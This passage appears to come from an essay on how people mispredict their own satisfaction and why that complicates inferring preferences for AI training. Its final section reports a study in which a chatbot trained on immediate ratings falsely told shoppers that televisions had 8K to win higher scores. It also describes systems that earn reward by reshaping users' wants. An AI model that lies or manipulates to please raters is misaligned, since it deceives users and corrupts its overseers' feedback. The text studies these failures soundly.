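| Event | Change in the first year | Change forecast for five years on | Actual change five years on | Error |
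|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Widows and widowers expected to recover about half of their lost satisfaction, but on average they recovered all of it. People who lost their jobs or became disabled also did better than they expected. The errors about separation and divorce could be due to chance. People who had just separated expected to be back to normal in five years, and on average they were right.

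The evidence that newly married people overestimate their future satisfaction is weak. The error was only marginally distinguishable from zero, and it shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had both made a forecast and answered again five years later.

These forecasts avoid some of the problems with the early experiments. People made them after living through the event, so they didn't have to imagine what losing a job is like. Neither question mentioned the event, which addresses much of Levine and colleagues' objection to the usual wording. The plant closures help rule out the explanation that gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs, since a closing factory dismisses workers whatever their mood. But the plant-closure group had only 358 people, so the size of the error is uncertain.

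Odermatt and Stutzer also calculated how strongly people's forecasts leaned towards their present satisfaction, using much the same formula as Loewenstein and colleagues used for projection bias. For the death of a spouse, the unrounded figures give

(−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017) ≈ 0.50,

which means that people failed to foresee half of their recovery. The values for unemployment, disability and marriage were 0.33, 0.56 and 0.48. They are close to the estimates from Amsterdam snacks and catalogue coats, but they measure more than a failure to predict one's own tastes. A widow may also be too pessimistic because she doesn't expect to meet someone else.

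To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at people who were still widowed or disabled five years later. Those still widowed had underestimated their satisfaction by 0.63 points, the same as everyone who had been widowed, so new partners can't explain the error. Those still disabled had also been too pessimistic. Both groups seem to have adapted more than they expected.

The order of the questions could also have created some of the error. People always rated their present lives first, and may have made their forecasts by adjusting that number. But then similar errors should have appeared after a separation, which also lowered satisfaction sharply. People might also use the scale differently after a misfortune, so that a widow's 7 means something different from her 7 before the death. A check using people's ratings of the previous year found no sign of this after widowhood or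 unemployment.

### Changes people don't get used to

The German figures contradict the claim that people adapt to everything. Five years after losing a job or becoming disabled, people were still less satisfied than before, even though the averages include those who had found work or recovered. People who stayed unemployed for all five years regained none of their lost satisfaction. If anything, they had been too optimistic just after losing their jobs, although the group was too small to be sure.

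The definition of disability in that study also included fairly mild cases. In 2007, Richard Lucas used German and British panel data to examine people with long-term disabilities, including severe ones. Their life satisfaction had fallen by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Many people with serious disabilities remain less satisfied with their lives, even if the average dialysis patient in Riis's study may have been in almost as good a mood as healthy people.

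People also misjudge which conditions they would get used to. Coleman cites a 2016 study in which most respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, but people actually adapt better to paraplegia. People with paraplegia can spend an afternoon thinking about something else. Distraction brings less relief from depression, because depression affects how people feel about whatever they are thinking about.

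Disappointment may itself lower well-being. *Cognitive forecasting and its link to life satisfaction* (Guitard and Jarden, 2022) describes research by Marco Bertoni and Luca Corazzini which found that falling short of a forecast lowered well-being by more than exceeding one raised it. In Guitard and Jarden's own study of 576 people, those who failed to reach the satisfaction they had predicted were also worse off on other measures. This is weak evidence that disappointment harmed them, because people whose lives have got worse will both miss their forecasts and feel bad. Still, it is a reason to care about the newly-weds' optimism even if marriage was the right choice for them.

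### Letting a coin decide

Most people who quit a job or leave a partner have reasons for it, so comparing them with people who stay is weak evidence of whether leaving was a good idea. To avoid this problem, Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), he analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. In most cases, heads meant making the change.

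People whose coin landed heads were about 25 per cent more likely to report having made the change. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later. If people torn between two options forecast both correctly, neither should make them happier than the other on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about changing their lives. This would fit the early experiments, in which students expected a break-up to hurt for longer than it did. However, Levitt did not ask people how happy they expected each choice to make them.

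A made-up example shows how a coin toss can reveal the effect of quitting. Suppose 50 per cent of people who get heads leave their jobs, against 40 per cent of those who get tails, and the heads group later averages 0.1 points happier. Only the extra 10 per cent can account for the difference, so quitting must have made them

0.1 / 0.10 = 1 point

happier. The same division magnifies any bias. If people who regretted following the coin tended to ignore the survey, and this alone raised the heads group's average by 0.1 points, the study would credit quitting with a whole point of happiness that it didn't cause.

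Many people ignored the survey. Levitt received 13,935 completed questionnaires after two months and 8,159 after six, the latter equal to 36 per cent of the tosses. He recruited people largely through his podcast, his blog and economics sites, and few people in the general population would let a coin decide about their marriage. Some may also have claimed to obey the coin when they hadn't. He discusses these problems at length and doubts that they seriously distort the effect on happiness, but with so many people missing, they could still do so.

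The follow-up was also short. The Germans who had just married were more satisfied than before, but most of that gain had gone five years later. Similarly, people who leave a dull job may be pleased with the new one at six months and have the same complaints about it in the third year. If Ines is truly undecided about her offer, the study gives her a modest reason to accept it, but it is little help with a decision whose main drawback is a daily drive that may never get easier.

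### Reaching the goal

Unlike the lottery winners, most people who want money, status or a close family spend years working for it, and they can choose the wrong goal even if they correctly predict that they will reach it. Self-determination theory distinguishes intrinsic goals, such as personal growth, close relationships and helping the community, from extrinsic ones, such as wealth, fame and an attractive image. It predicts that reaching intrinsic goals will satisfy people more because these goals meet basic psychological needs more directly.

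In *The Path Taken* (2009), Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci followed 147 graduates of two American universities from their first year after college to their second. The graduates rated how important various goals were and how far they had achieved each one. Those who cared more about a goal, whether intrinsic or extrinsic, tended to make more progress towards it. Progress towards intrinsic goals was associated with better psychological health. Progress towards extrinsic goals was not, and was instead associated with more signs of distress, such as anxiety and unpleasant feelings.

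Changes in how well the graduates felt their needs were being met statistically accounted for the link between intrinsic goals and health. But the study didn't assign anyone to a goal. Someone who becomes depressed may start to see her friendships as failures while her salary stays the same, and this alone would link well-being more closely to intrinsic goals. Few of the graduates can have become rich or famous two years out of college; they were reporting how much progress they felt they had made.

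The Swedish lottery study found that money made winners more satisfied, but the finding that graduates did not benefit from attaining wealth can also be right. A graduate who sets out to become wealthy may work long hours and see less of her friends, and a lottery winner doesn't have to. The distress that went with the graduates' success could come from what they gave up for the money, which lottery studies can't measure.

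Kennon Sheldon and others tested more directly whether people overrate extrinsic goals in *Extrinsic Value Orientation and Affective Forecasting* (2010). People who cared relatively more about money, fame and image were less happy than others but believed more strongly that reaching such goals would make them happy. The researchers then randomly assigned people to pursue either three extrinsic or three intrinsic goals for four weeks. People who attained intrinsic goals tended to become happier, but those who attained extrinsic goals did not, including those who valued such goals most.

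A third study examined why those people expected so much. They believed that money and status would give them autonomy and competence, which suggests that they wanted what everyone needs, according to the theory, but were mistaken about how to get it. However, four weeks is too short a time to become wealthy, and a goal assigned by a researcher may mean less to people than one they have had since their teens.

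Home buyers in Germany provide a longer test. They become more satisfied with life after moving into a home they have bought, but in the long run the gain is smaller than they expected. This overestimate comes mainly from buyers with extrinsic life goals. The result agrees with Sheldon's experiment, and it comes from people who chose their own goal and paid for it.

Extrinsic goals aren't always harmful. Emma Bradshaw and others pooled about a hundred studies in 2023 and found the clearest harm where extrinsic goals outweighed intrinsic ones. A person can want a higher salary and still have a good life, and someone who can't pay the rent probably needs a higher salary to have one.

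### What people say they want and what moves them

A goal can also fail to satisfy because it doesn't suit the person pursuing it. David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that people have two kinds of motive. Explicit motives are the ones people report when asked. Implicit motives are lasting tendencies to enjoy certain kinds of experience, such as doing something well, being close to others or having an effect on them. People may not know which of their implicit motives are strong.

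Since people can't report their implicit motives directly, researchers have them write short stories about ambiguous pictures. If a woman sees a picture of two people at a desk and writes about how they became friends, a trained coder counts it as a sign of a motive for affiliation. If she writes about their efforts to invent a better engine, the coder counts it as a sign of a motive for achievement. McClelland and his co-authors held that implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while explicit motives predict the choices people make when they stop to think about what sort of person they are.

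The two kinds of measure hardly agree. Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found an average correlation of about .13 when they pooled the research in 2014. The stories are a fairly unreliable measure, which lowers the figure, but not by much. If the stories had a reliability of .6 and the questionnaires .8, correcting for random error would raise the correlation only to

.13 / √(.6 × .8) ≈ .19.

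Someone can sincerely say that she wants to lead a department, perhaps because her family admires leaders, and get little pleasure from leading one. In 1998 Joachim Brunstein, Oliver Schultheiss and Ruth Grässmann reported two studies of students' goals and moods. Students felt better when they made progress towards goals that matched their implicit motives, but not when they made progress towards other goals. Students who were strongly committed to goals that didn't match their motives tended to feel worse over time.

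Picturing a goal vividly may help people notice a mismatch before they commit themselves. In experiments that Schultheiss and Brunstein published in 1999, some people first imagined in detail what pursuing an assigned goal would be like. Their commitment to the goal then depended more on their implicit motives than it did without this exercise. Listing reasons, by contrast, led some of the women in the poster experiment to choose a picture they later liked less. Ines might learn more by imagining an ordinary Tuesday in the new office, including the drive, than by listing what is good about the job.

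### Are the three needs really universal?

McClelland thought people differ in what satisfies them, while Deci and Ryan hold that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness. Both could be partly right, since people might all need some closeness and still differ in how much they enjoy more of it. Julia Schüler, Veronika Brandstätter and Sheldon compared the two ideas in 2013 and reported some support for each.

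Most of the evidence for universal needs consists of correlations between questionnaires that overlap. A need-satisfaction scale may include questions about whether people feel capable and close to those they care about, while a well-being scale may include questions about whether they think well of themselves and have warm relationships. People who answer yes to the first set will usually answer yes to the second, so the correlation doesn't establish that meeting a need improved their well-being.

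Mood can produce a correlation even when the questions differ. If good mood correlates .5 with need satisfaction and .6 with well-being, it contributes

.5 × .6 = .30

to the correlation between them, even if meeting the needs has no effect. Following people over time helps a little, but when someone's mood improves, both of her scores may rise together.

In 2001, Sheldon, Andrew Elliot and others asked students to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period and then rate how far it had involved each of ten possible needs. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem were consistently the top four, while money and luxury mattered less. Self-esteem is not on Deci and Ryan's list, and its high score shows a difficulty with the method. People tend to think well of themselves after something has gone well, so self-esteem could be a result of satisfying events rather than a need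 that they meet.

The strongest cultural objection to Deci and Ryan's theory concerns autonomy. In 1999 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that white American children worked hardest at a task they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had chosen it. Deci and Ryan can answer that a child may wholeheartedly endorse her mother's choice, which would count as autonomy under their definition. But with that definition, researchers can't test the theory by counting how many choices people make.

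Surveys give the universal claim more support. Beiwen Chen and others (2015) studied 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need was associated with well-being to about the same degree in all four countries. The association did not reliably depend on how strongly people wanted the need met, as one would expect if needs are different from wants. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) also found, in surveys from 123 countries, that people whose needs were met reported greater well-being in every region. However, food, shelter and money for basics best predicted how people rated their lives as a whole, while social contact and respect mattered more for pleasant feelings.

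These studies compare people at one time, so the overlap between the scales remains a problem in every country. Measuring need satisfaction before and after major life events could provide a stronger test. Losing a job can take away a person's sense of competence and much of her daily company, which might explain why the long-term unemployed in Germany did not recover. But widowhood takes away many people's closest relationship, and the average widowed person returned to her old level of satisfaction within five years. Friends, children or a new partner may have met the need instead, but Odermatt and Stutzer had no measure of this.

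## Inferring what people want from mistaken choices

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want from what they choose, because choices are easier to record than satisfaction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods used in both fields. Economists estimate how much people value features of a car, for example, and use the estimates to predict who would gain from a tax that no government has tried. In the AI version, called inverse reinforcement learning, researchers use a program to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is the set of numerical scores a learning system uses to rank outcomes. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

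These methods work well when people know what they will like. But people choose what they expect will satisfy them, and if they are wrong, a researcher may mistake the error for a preference.

### The Boltzmann model

Two people with the same tastes may choose differently, so researchers usually model the probability of a choice. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(b × its value). With two options, A and B, the chance of choosing A is

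exp(b × value of A) / [exp(b × value of A) + exp(b × value of B)].

The number b, often called the rationality parameter, measures how closely choices follow value. If b is 0, people choose at random. If b is very large, they almost always take the option they value more.

Economists call this formula the logit model and AI researchers call it softmax. Economists usually assume that each person picks what is best for her at that moment, and that her choices look random only because the researcher can't see all her reasons. AI researchers more often treat the randomness as part of how she chooses. In both versions, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the options' values, so a researcher can't use the model to tell whether someone wants either option.

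Suppose a thousand people face a choice like Ines's. They expect 8 from job A and 6 from job B, but would experience 5 in A and 6 in B. They choose by what they expect, so with b = 1 the share choosing A is

exp(8) / [exp(8) + exp(6)] ≈ 0.88.

A researcher who assumes that people forecast correctly will infer that A is worth two points more than B, when it gives one point less. If people had forecast correctly, only 27 per cent would have chosen A. A larger sample would make the researcher more confident of the wrong ranking. The randomness in the model can't account for the mistake, because as long as b is above zero, the model predicts that most people will choose the better option, and here most choose the worse one.

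### Many explanations for the same choices

The researcher can try to allow for forecast errors, but choices depend only on the sum of the experienced value and the error. In each of the four rows below, people expect 8 from A and 6 from B, so 88 per cent choose A.

| Experienced value of A | Experienced value of B | Error about A | Error about B | More satisfying job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | +3 | 0 | B, by 1 |
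| 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 | neither |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | A, by 2 |
| 9 | 4 | −1 | +2 | A, by 5 |

The value of b is uncertain too. People who value A four points more and have a b of 0.5 would choose in the same proportions. So would people who value B two points more and have a b of −1, which means they tend to choose what they like less.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns the first into the second. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

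When many explanations fit, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does, that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, and that she wants the opposite and always fails. Each takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of her wants and biases is longer because it contains more information. And for any sensible account, there is another of about the same length in which both her wants and her way of pursuing them are reversed.

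The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it fails in some contrived languages. Nor is the task hopeless, since people work out what their friends want every day. They can do this because they already roughly agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such agreements normative assumptions and argue that a program needs some too, because no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

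Economists have long made an assumption of this kind, called rational expectations, which is that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from data and attribute everything else in a choice to preference. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and the forecasting experiments are evidence against extending it to feelings. Sometimes researchers can instead assume the preference and infer the belief. This works for tennis because the server clearly wants to win. In a study of professional players that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers made that assumption and used where players aimed their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances.

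*Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) models applicants who misjudge their chances of getting a place, for example at a school. Their choices depend on the chances they believe they have, but their welfare depends on the real ones, so the model needs separate formulas for decision utility and for what applicants can actually expect to gain. Researchers could use admission records to measure how far off the applicants were, but no record exists of how much a school would have pleased someone who didn't attend it.

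An experiment could distinguish between some of the rows in the table. If the researcher told people how workers in each job actually felt, and people believed it, the share choosing A would fall to 27 per cent in the first row and stay at 88 per cent in the third. But this approach assumes that informed people choose correctly, which is also a normative assumption, though a more plausible one than assuming that people never make mistakes.

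### Assuming a bias or learning it

The most direct remedy is to include a particular bias in the model, as Loewenstein and colleagues did with their formula for projection bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for temptation and false beliefs. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, where she stops to eat. Under the usual model, we would infer that she prefers doughnuts or that she chooses rather randomly. Evans and colleagues instead allow for people who discount a reward that is d steps away by a factor of 1 / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. From a distance Alice values the café more, but at the shop door she values the doughnut more because it is immediate. Beth, who has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route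 to avoid the shop.

The program takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience and calculates how probable each is, given the person's behaviour. In one test, its data were three trips in which someone ate twice at the doughnut shop and once, after a detour like Beth's, at the café. It calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent agreed, a majority so small that it could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as their standard, but people who watch Alice may share a mistaken theory about her. They also assumed that what she wants from a distance is her real preference, which her behaviour doesn't prove.

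Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, works through the nights before the deadline and still misses it. She probably underestimated how long the paper would take. A program that attributes her behaviour to impatience may infer that she enjoys writing at night, and might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

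Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through small grids, then used it to infer which squares those people valued. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either know what the person wanted in some tasks or assume that the person plans fairly well. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a program could earn by acting on the inferred preferences, averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people.

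| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with some wants known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, assuming fairly good planning | 86.4% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but the score fell to about zero when Shah and colleagues removed the starting assumption that people plan fairly well. The neural network was also imprecise. For simulated people who planned perfectly, the learned planners earned only about 87 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact planning formula. The exact formula also did better than learning for simulated people with a mild bias, such as Alice's, although it failed badly for some who chose more randomly. The study tested only simulated people, and real people's biases may vary from one task to another.

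A researcher could also ask people how satisfied they are after they choose. If workers in job A report 5 and workers in job B report 6, the forecast for A appears to have been three points too high. Some AI researchers have begun to train systems on such later ratings. But people rate only the job they took. The 12 per cent who chose B may dislike driving more than the others, who might have rated B differently. Random assignment, like the dormitory lottery, removes this problem, but few employers would agree to it. The wording of the question also matters, as Levine and colleagues found, and someone still has to decide that a rating is better evidence than a choice.

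### How much a wrong model matters

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. But the proof relies on a very unnatural case, in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

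Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D.

Here D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's actual ones, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c measures how sharply her choices distinguish one reward function from similar ones. Halving D halves the largest possible error. The result requires, roughly, that raising the value of an option never makes people less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails.

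The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that modeled them as skilled pilots would therefore be wrong about where they were trying to land. The program inferred the intended landing place more accurately as the researchers moved its model closer to how people played.

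The bound is less reassuring when people make forecast errors. In the job example, a Boltzmann model with the correct values predicts that 27 per cent of people will choose A, but 88 per cent do, so D is large. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model of the person were right, so they don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of how anyone could know that the model is right.

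### What a comparison means

Many AI systems learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two answers or two short clips of behaviour and say which is better, and a program fits a reward function to their replies, usually with the Boltzmann formula. For clips, researchers have mostly assumed that people prefer the one with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the decisions in a clip by how far they fall short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part, then

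regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the most reward that anyone could still earn from it.

In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. Another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Suppose a scrape is worth −1 point, a safe position 10, and being about to crash −50 (these numbers are invented). The first car starts safe and loses nothing during the clip, so its regret is 10 − (0 − 50) = 60. The second car starts in a position worth 9, because even the best driver would scrape the wall, so its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. The car about to crash has the higher total reward, 0 against −1, but the car that escaped has the lower regret, and most people would also prefer it.

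Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, enough comparisons will reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. There is no such guarantee if people compare clips by total reward. In a game played on a grid, regret also predicted people's preferences better than total reward did, and programs that learned from the regret model behaved better.

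However, anyone who judges a clip by regret has to forecast how well things will go after it ends. People who wrongly expect to love job A will think that someone who accepts it has decided well. The regret model corrects a misunderstanding of what people's answers mean, but it doesn't correct their mistaken forecasts.

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. In an experiment with 124 people, showing some of them each route's regret and others its total reward moved their preferences towards the number they saw. Training groups of ten people to judge by one of these quantities also moved their preferences towards it, but the inferred reward function became more accurate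 only for people trained to use regret. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the training in total reward carried over, perhaps because working out regret had tired people. Rewording the question helped in some cases.

All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what their preferences were supposed to reflect. For a job or a marriage, which has no such rules, a new question might help people express their preferences more clearly, or it might change those preferences, as asking for reasons did in the poster experiment.

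### Results from 2026

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases leave no trace in behaviour. Suppose a woman enjoys half the thrillers she watches but counts 40 per cent of the disappointing ones as good. Her impression is that thrillers please her

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

of the time. If her perception of other films is distorted in the same way, she will choose exactly like someone who sees clearly and really does enjoy films at those higher rates. However long a recommendation system watches the two of them, it can only guess which is which.

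The more confident some people are in an option, the more readily they dismiss disappointments with it, which is a form of confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person may stay with a worse option forever. They also show that a system can detect this bias by making her favourite option fail several times in a row, because she will keep choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. The test can fail for other biases, and it requires the system to deliberately give her several bad experiences. It is still unknown whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

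People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If a system can assume only that her choices get close to the best over time, it can learn which kind is best for her but not how much she likes the other kinds, because she may stop watching them. It can learn more if her choices follow the Boltzmann model, because she will then keep watching the other kinds in proportions that reflect how much she likes them. Both results assume that experience teaches people what they like, but it seems not to have taught the car owners in Schwarz and Xu's study.

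*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying b between responses, so that a program can give less weight to a biased response without ignoring everyone who faced the same question. In the job example, reducing b equally for everyone would leave A in first place, but reducing it only for people who overrated A could put B first. This would require a way to identify those people.

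More varied choices can help too. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people whose quick reactions and careful thinking both affect every choice. In this model, choices between two options can't reveal the ranking from careful thinking, but choices among three can, because adding a third option changes the odds between the first two, which never happens in the Boltzmann model. The method depends on the model being right, and it recovers only what people prefer after careful thought. Those preferences may still rest on a bad forecast of what will satisfy them.

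### Which preference should count

A method for correcting mistakes has to define what a mistake is. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) distinguishes how people decide from the standard for judging their choices. Evidence about how someone decided might show that a short-term desire produced the choice. Calling the choice a mistake also requires a judgment that the person's long-term desires matter more.

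A researcher could try to infer at least four things: what people choose, what they would choose if they were well informed, how satisfied they will be, and what they value after reflection. These can conflict. Suppose a woman takes job A so that she can send the extra pay to her parents, although she would be happier in job B. Even if she knew this, she might still choose A and stand by that choice after reflection.

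Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones showed in 2012 that people sometimes knowingly choose options that they don't expect to make them happiest. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but when they differed, they often did so in a consistent direction. Purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain the differences.

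These people chose against their own predictions of what would make them happier, so misprediction doesn't explain their choices. A system that maximised their happiness would overrule a deliberate decision. However, the choices were hypothetical, and some may have been mistakes of the kind Hsee and Hastie describe, in which people fail to act on a good prediction. The answers alone don't show whether a woman is putting her family above her happiness or is afraid of looking foolish.

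The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't form the informed preferences that seem to avoid this problem. Nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, so someone without children can't compare life with and without a child by imagining both. Having a child may also change the values she uses to compare them. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

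Gilbert would advise asking parents how they feel. Paul replies that someone who chose only by such reports would be setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of her life. This seems too strong, since people can treat others' reports as evidence and still make up their own minds. But she is right that parenthood has already changed the people giving the reports. If they say they are glad they had children, it isn't obvious that this should settle the matter for someone who doesn't yet share their values.

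*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests a rule for changes like these. A person's earlier preferences should count if they changed because she gave in to temptation, and her later ones should count if they changed because of illness or parenthood. The rule fits many cases, but applying it requires first deciding what counts as a temptation. Schelling's example of women who change their minds about anaesthesia during childbirth could fit either part of the rule.

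In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the view, held by many AI researchers, that a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that satisfying a preference isn't always good. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should agree on. A good tutor, for example, doesn't just give a pupil whatever answer she asks for. This standard lets the tutor consider the pupil's long-term interests without having to work out everything she wants. But people have to negotiate such standards, and to do that well they still need evidence about what helps pupils.

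*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. If a system is rewarded only for satisfying the preferences people express, it can earn that reward by changing what they want. Asking people to reflect more is an imperfect safeguard, because a system can influence their reflection too.

### The case against overriding choices

The evidence on forecasting doesn't imply that anyone else should choose for people. A woman who picks job A may know things that a system doesn't, such as that her parents need money. Studies of forecast errors mostly report averages, which may not apply to her. Making her own decisions may also be part of a good life, as Deci and Ryan's account of autonomy implies. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is also politically uncomfortable, because if one can explain any behaviour as a failed attempt to get something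 else, a company or government can always claim to be giving people what they really want.

A simple calculation shows how sure a system would need to be. Suppose that it replaces A with B and is right with probability p. If it is right, she gains one point, and if it is wrong, she loses two. On average, she gains only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2,

so p must be above two-thirds. If she also loses half a point because she minds being overruled, p must be above 0.83. Few of the methods described here could justify that much confidence about one person's job.

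Giving her information, such as reports from people who already do job A, is less risky because it leaves the decision to her. Walsh and Ayton found that people tend to discount such reports, so some will still choose badly. If she chooses A after hearing the reports, the system can ask her why.

The argument for stronger help is most convincing when people ask for it in advance. Beth takes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, and she might be glad of a navigation system that did this for her without asking each time. By choosing that setting, she would tell the system which preference to follow, so it wouldn't have to infer this from her behaviour, and she could change the setting if she decided she would rather have the doughnut.

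## AI systems trained on immediate approval or use

Developers train most chatbots and feeds on what people approve of and click on, which they can record easily and immediately, rather than waiting for users to pick a setting as Beth might. For a chatbot, they fit a reward function to comparisons of answers by people (or by an AI model standing in for them), then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher. For a feed, a program predicts how likely a user is to reply to, share or linger on each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. What the user does next becomes data for later predictions.

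Either method can leave people less satisfied than their ratings or clicks suggest, and a wrong forecast is only one possible reason. For example, a man might watch videos until two in the morning because he wrongly expects to feel fine the next day. He might instead know he will be exhausted but lack the self-control to stop, or not know how late it is because the app hides the clock. The harm could also fall on someone else, if he sleeps late and has no regrets but his noise kept the neighbours awake.

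### Rating advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot gives better advice when it is trained on ratings made after the consequences are known. In their main task, a customer wants a product that meets some requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the prices and features of three products. The customer can't see the table, so she has to ask the chatbot about them before buying one product or none.

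Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a $400 television would have met the requirement scores 400/500 = 0.8.

The researchers trained two of Meta's small Llama language models. A larger Llama model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better, so the training used no human ratings. In one version, the larger model judged right after the customer's decision, while in the other it was first shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the new television had 8K.

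Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied but their purchases worse, until the average score fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K, but the chatbot trained this way claimed that two did. The chatbot trained on later ratings correctly answered that none did.

The timing of a customer's rating can change which answer training rewards. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a television and none is suitable. An honest answer sends her home with nothing, and she rates the service 3 out of 5. A false answer sells her a television she expects to love, and she rates the service 5, so training on these ratings rewards lying. If she instead rates the service after plugging in the television, she gives it a 1, because the chatbot's false answer changed her expectations but not what the television does. Liang and colleagues argue that even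 a somewhat inaccurate simulation of the outcome removes the reward for raising false hopes, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

They then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped for an assigned product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and were allowed to return it, and everyone rated the service again.

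| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would think the two chatbots were equally good. But for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings were not reliably related to how good their purchases were.

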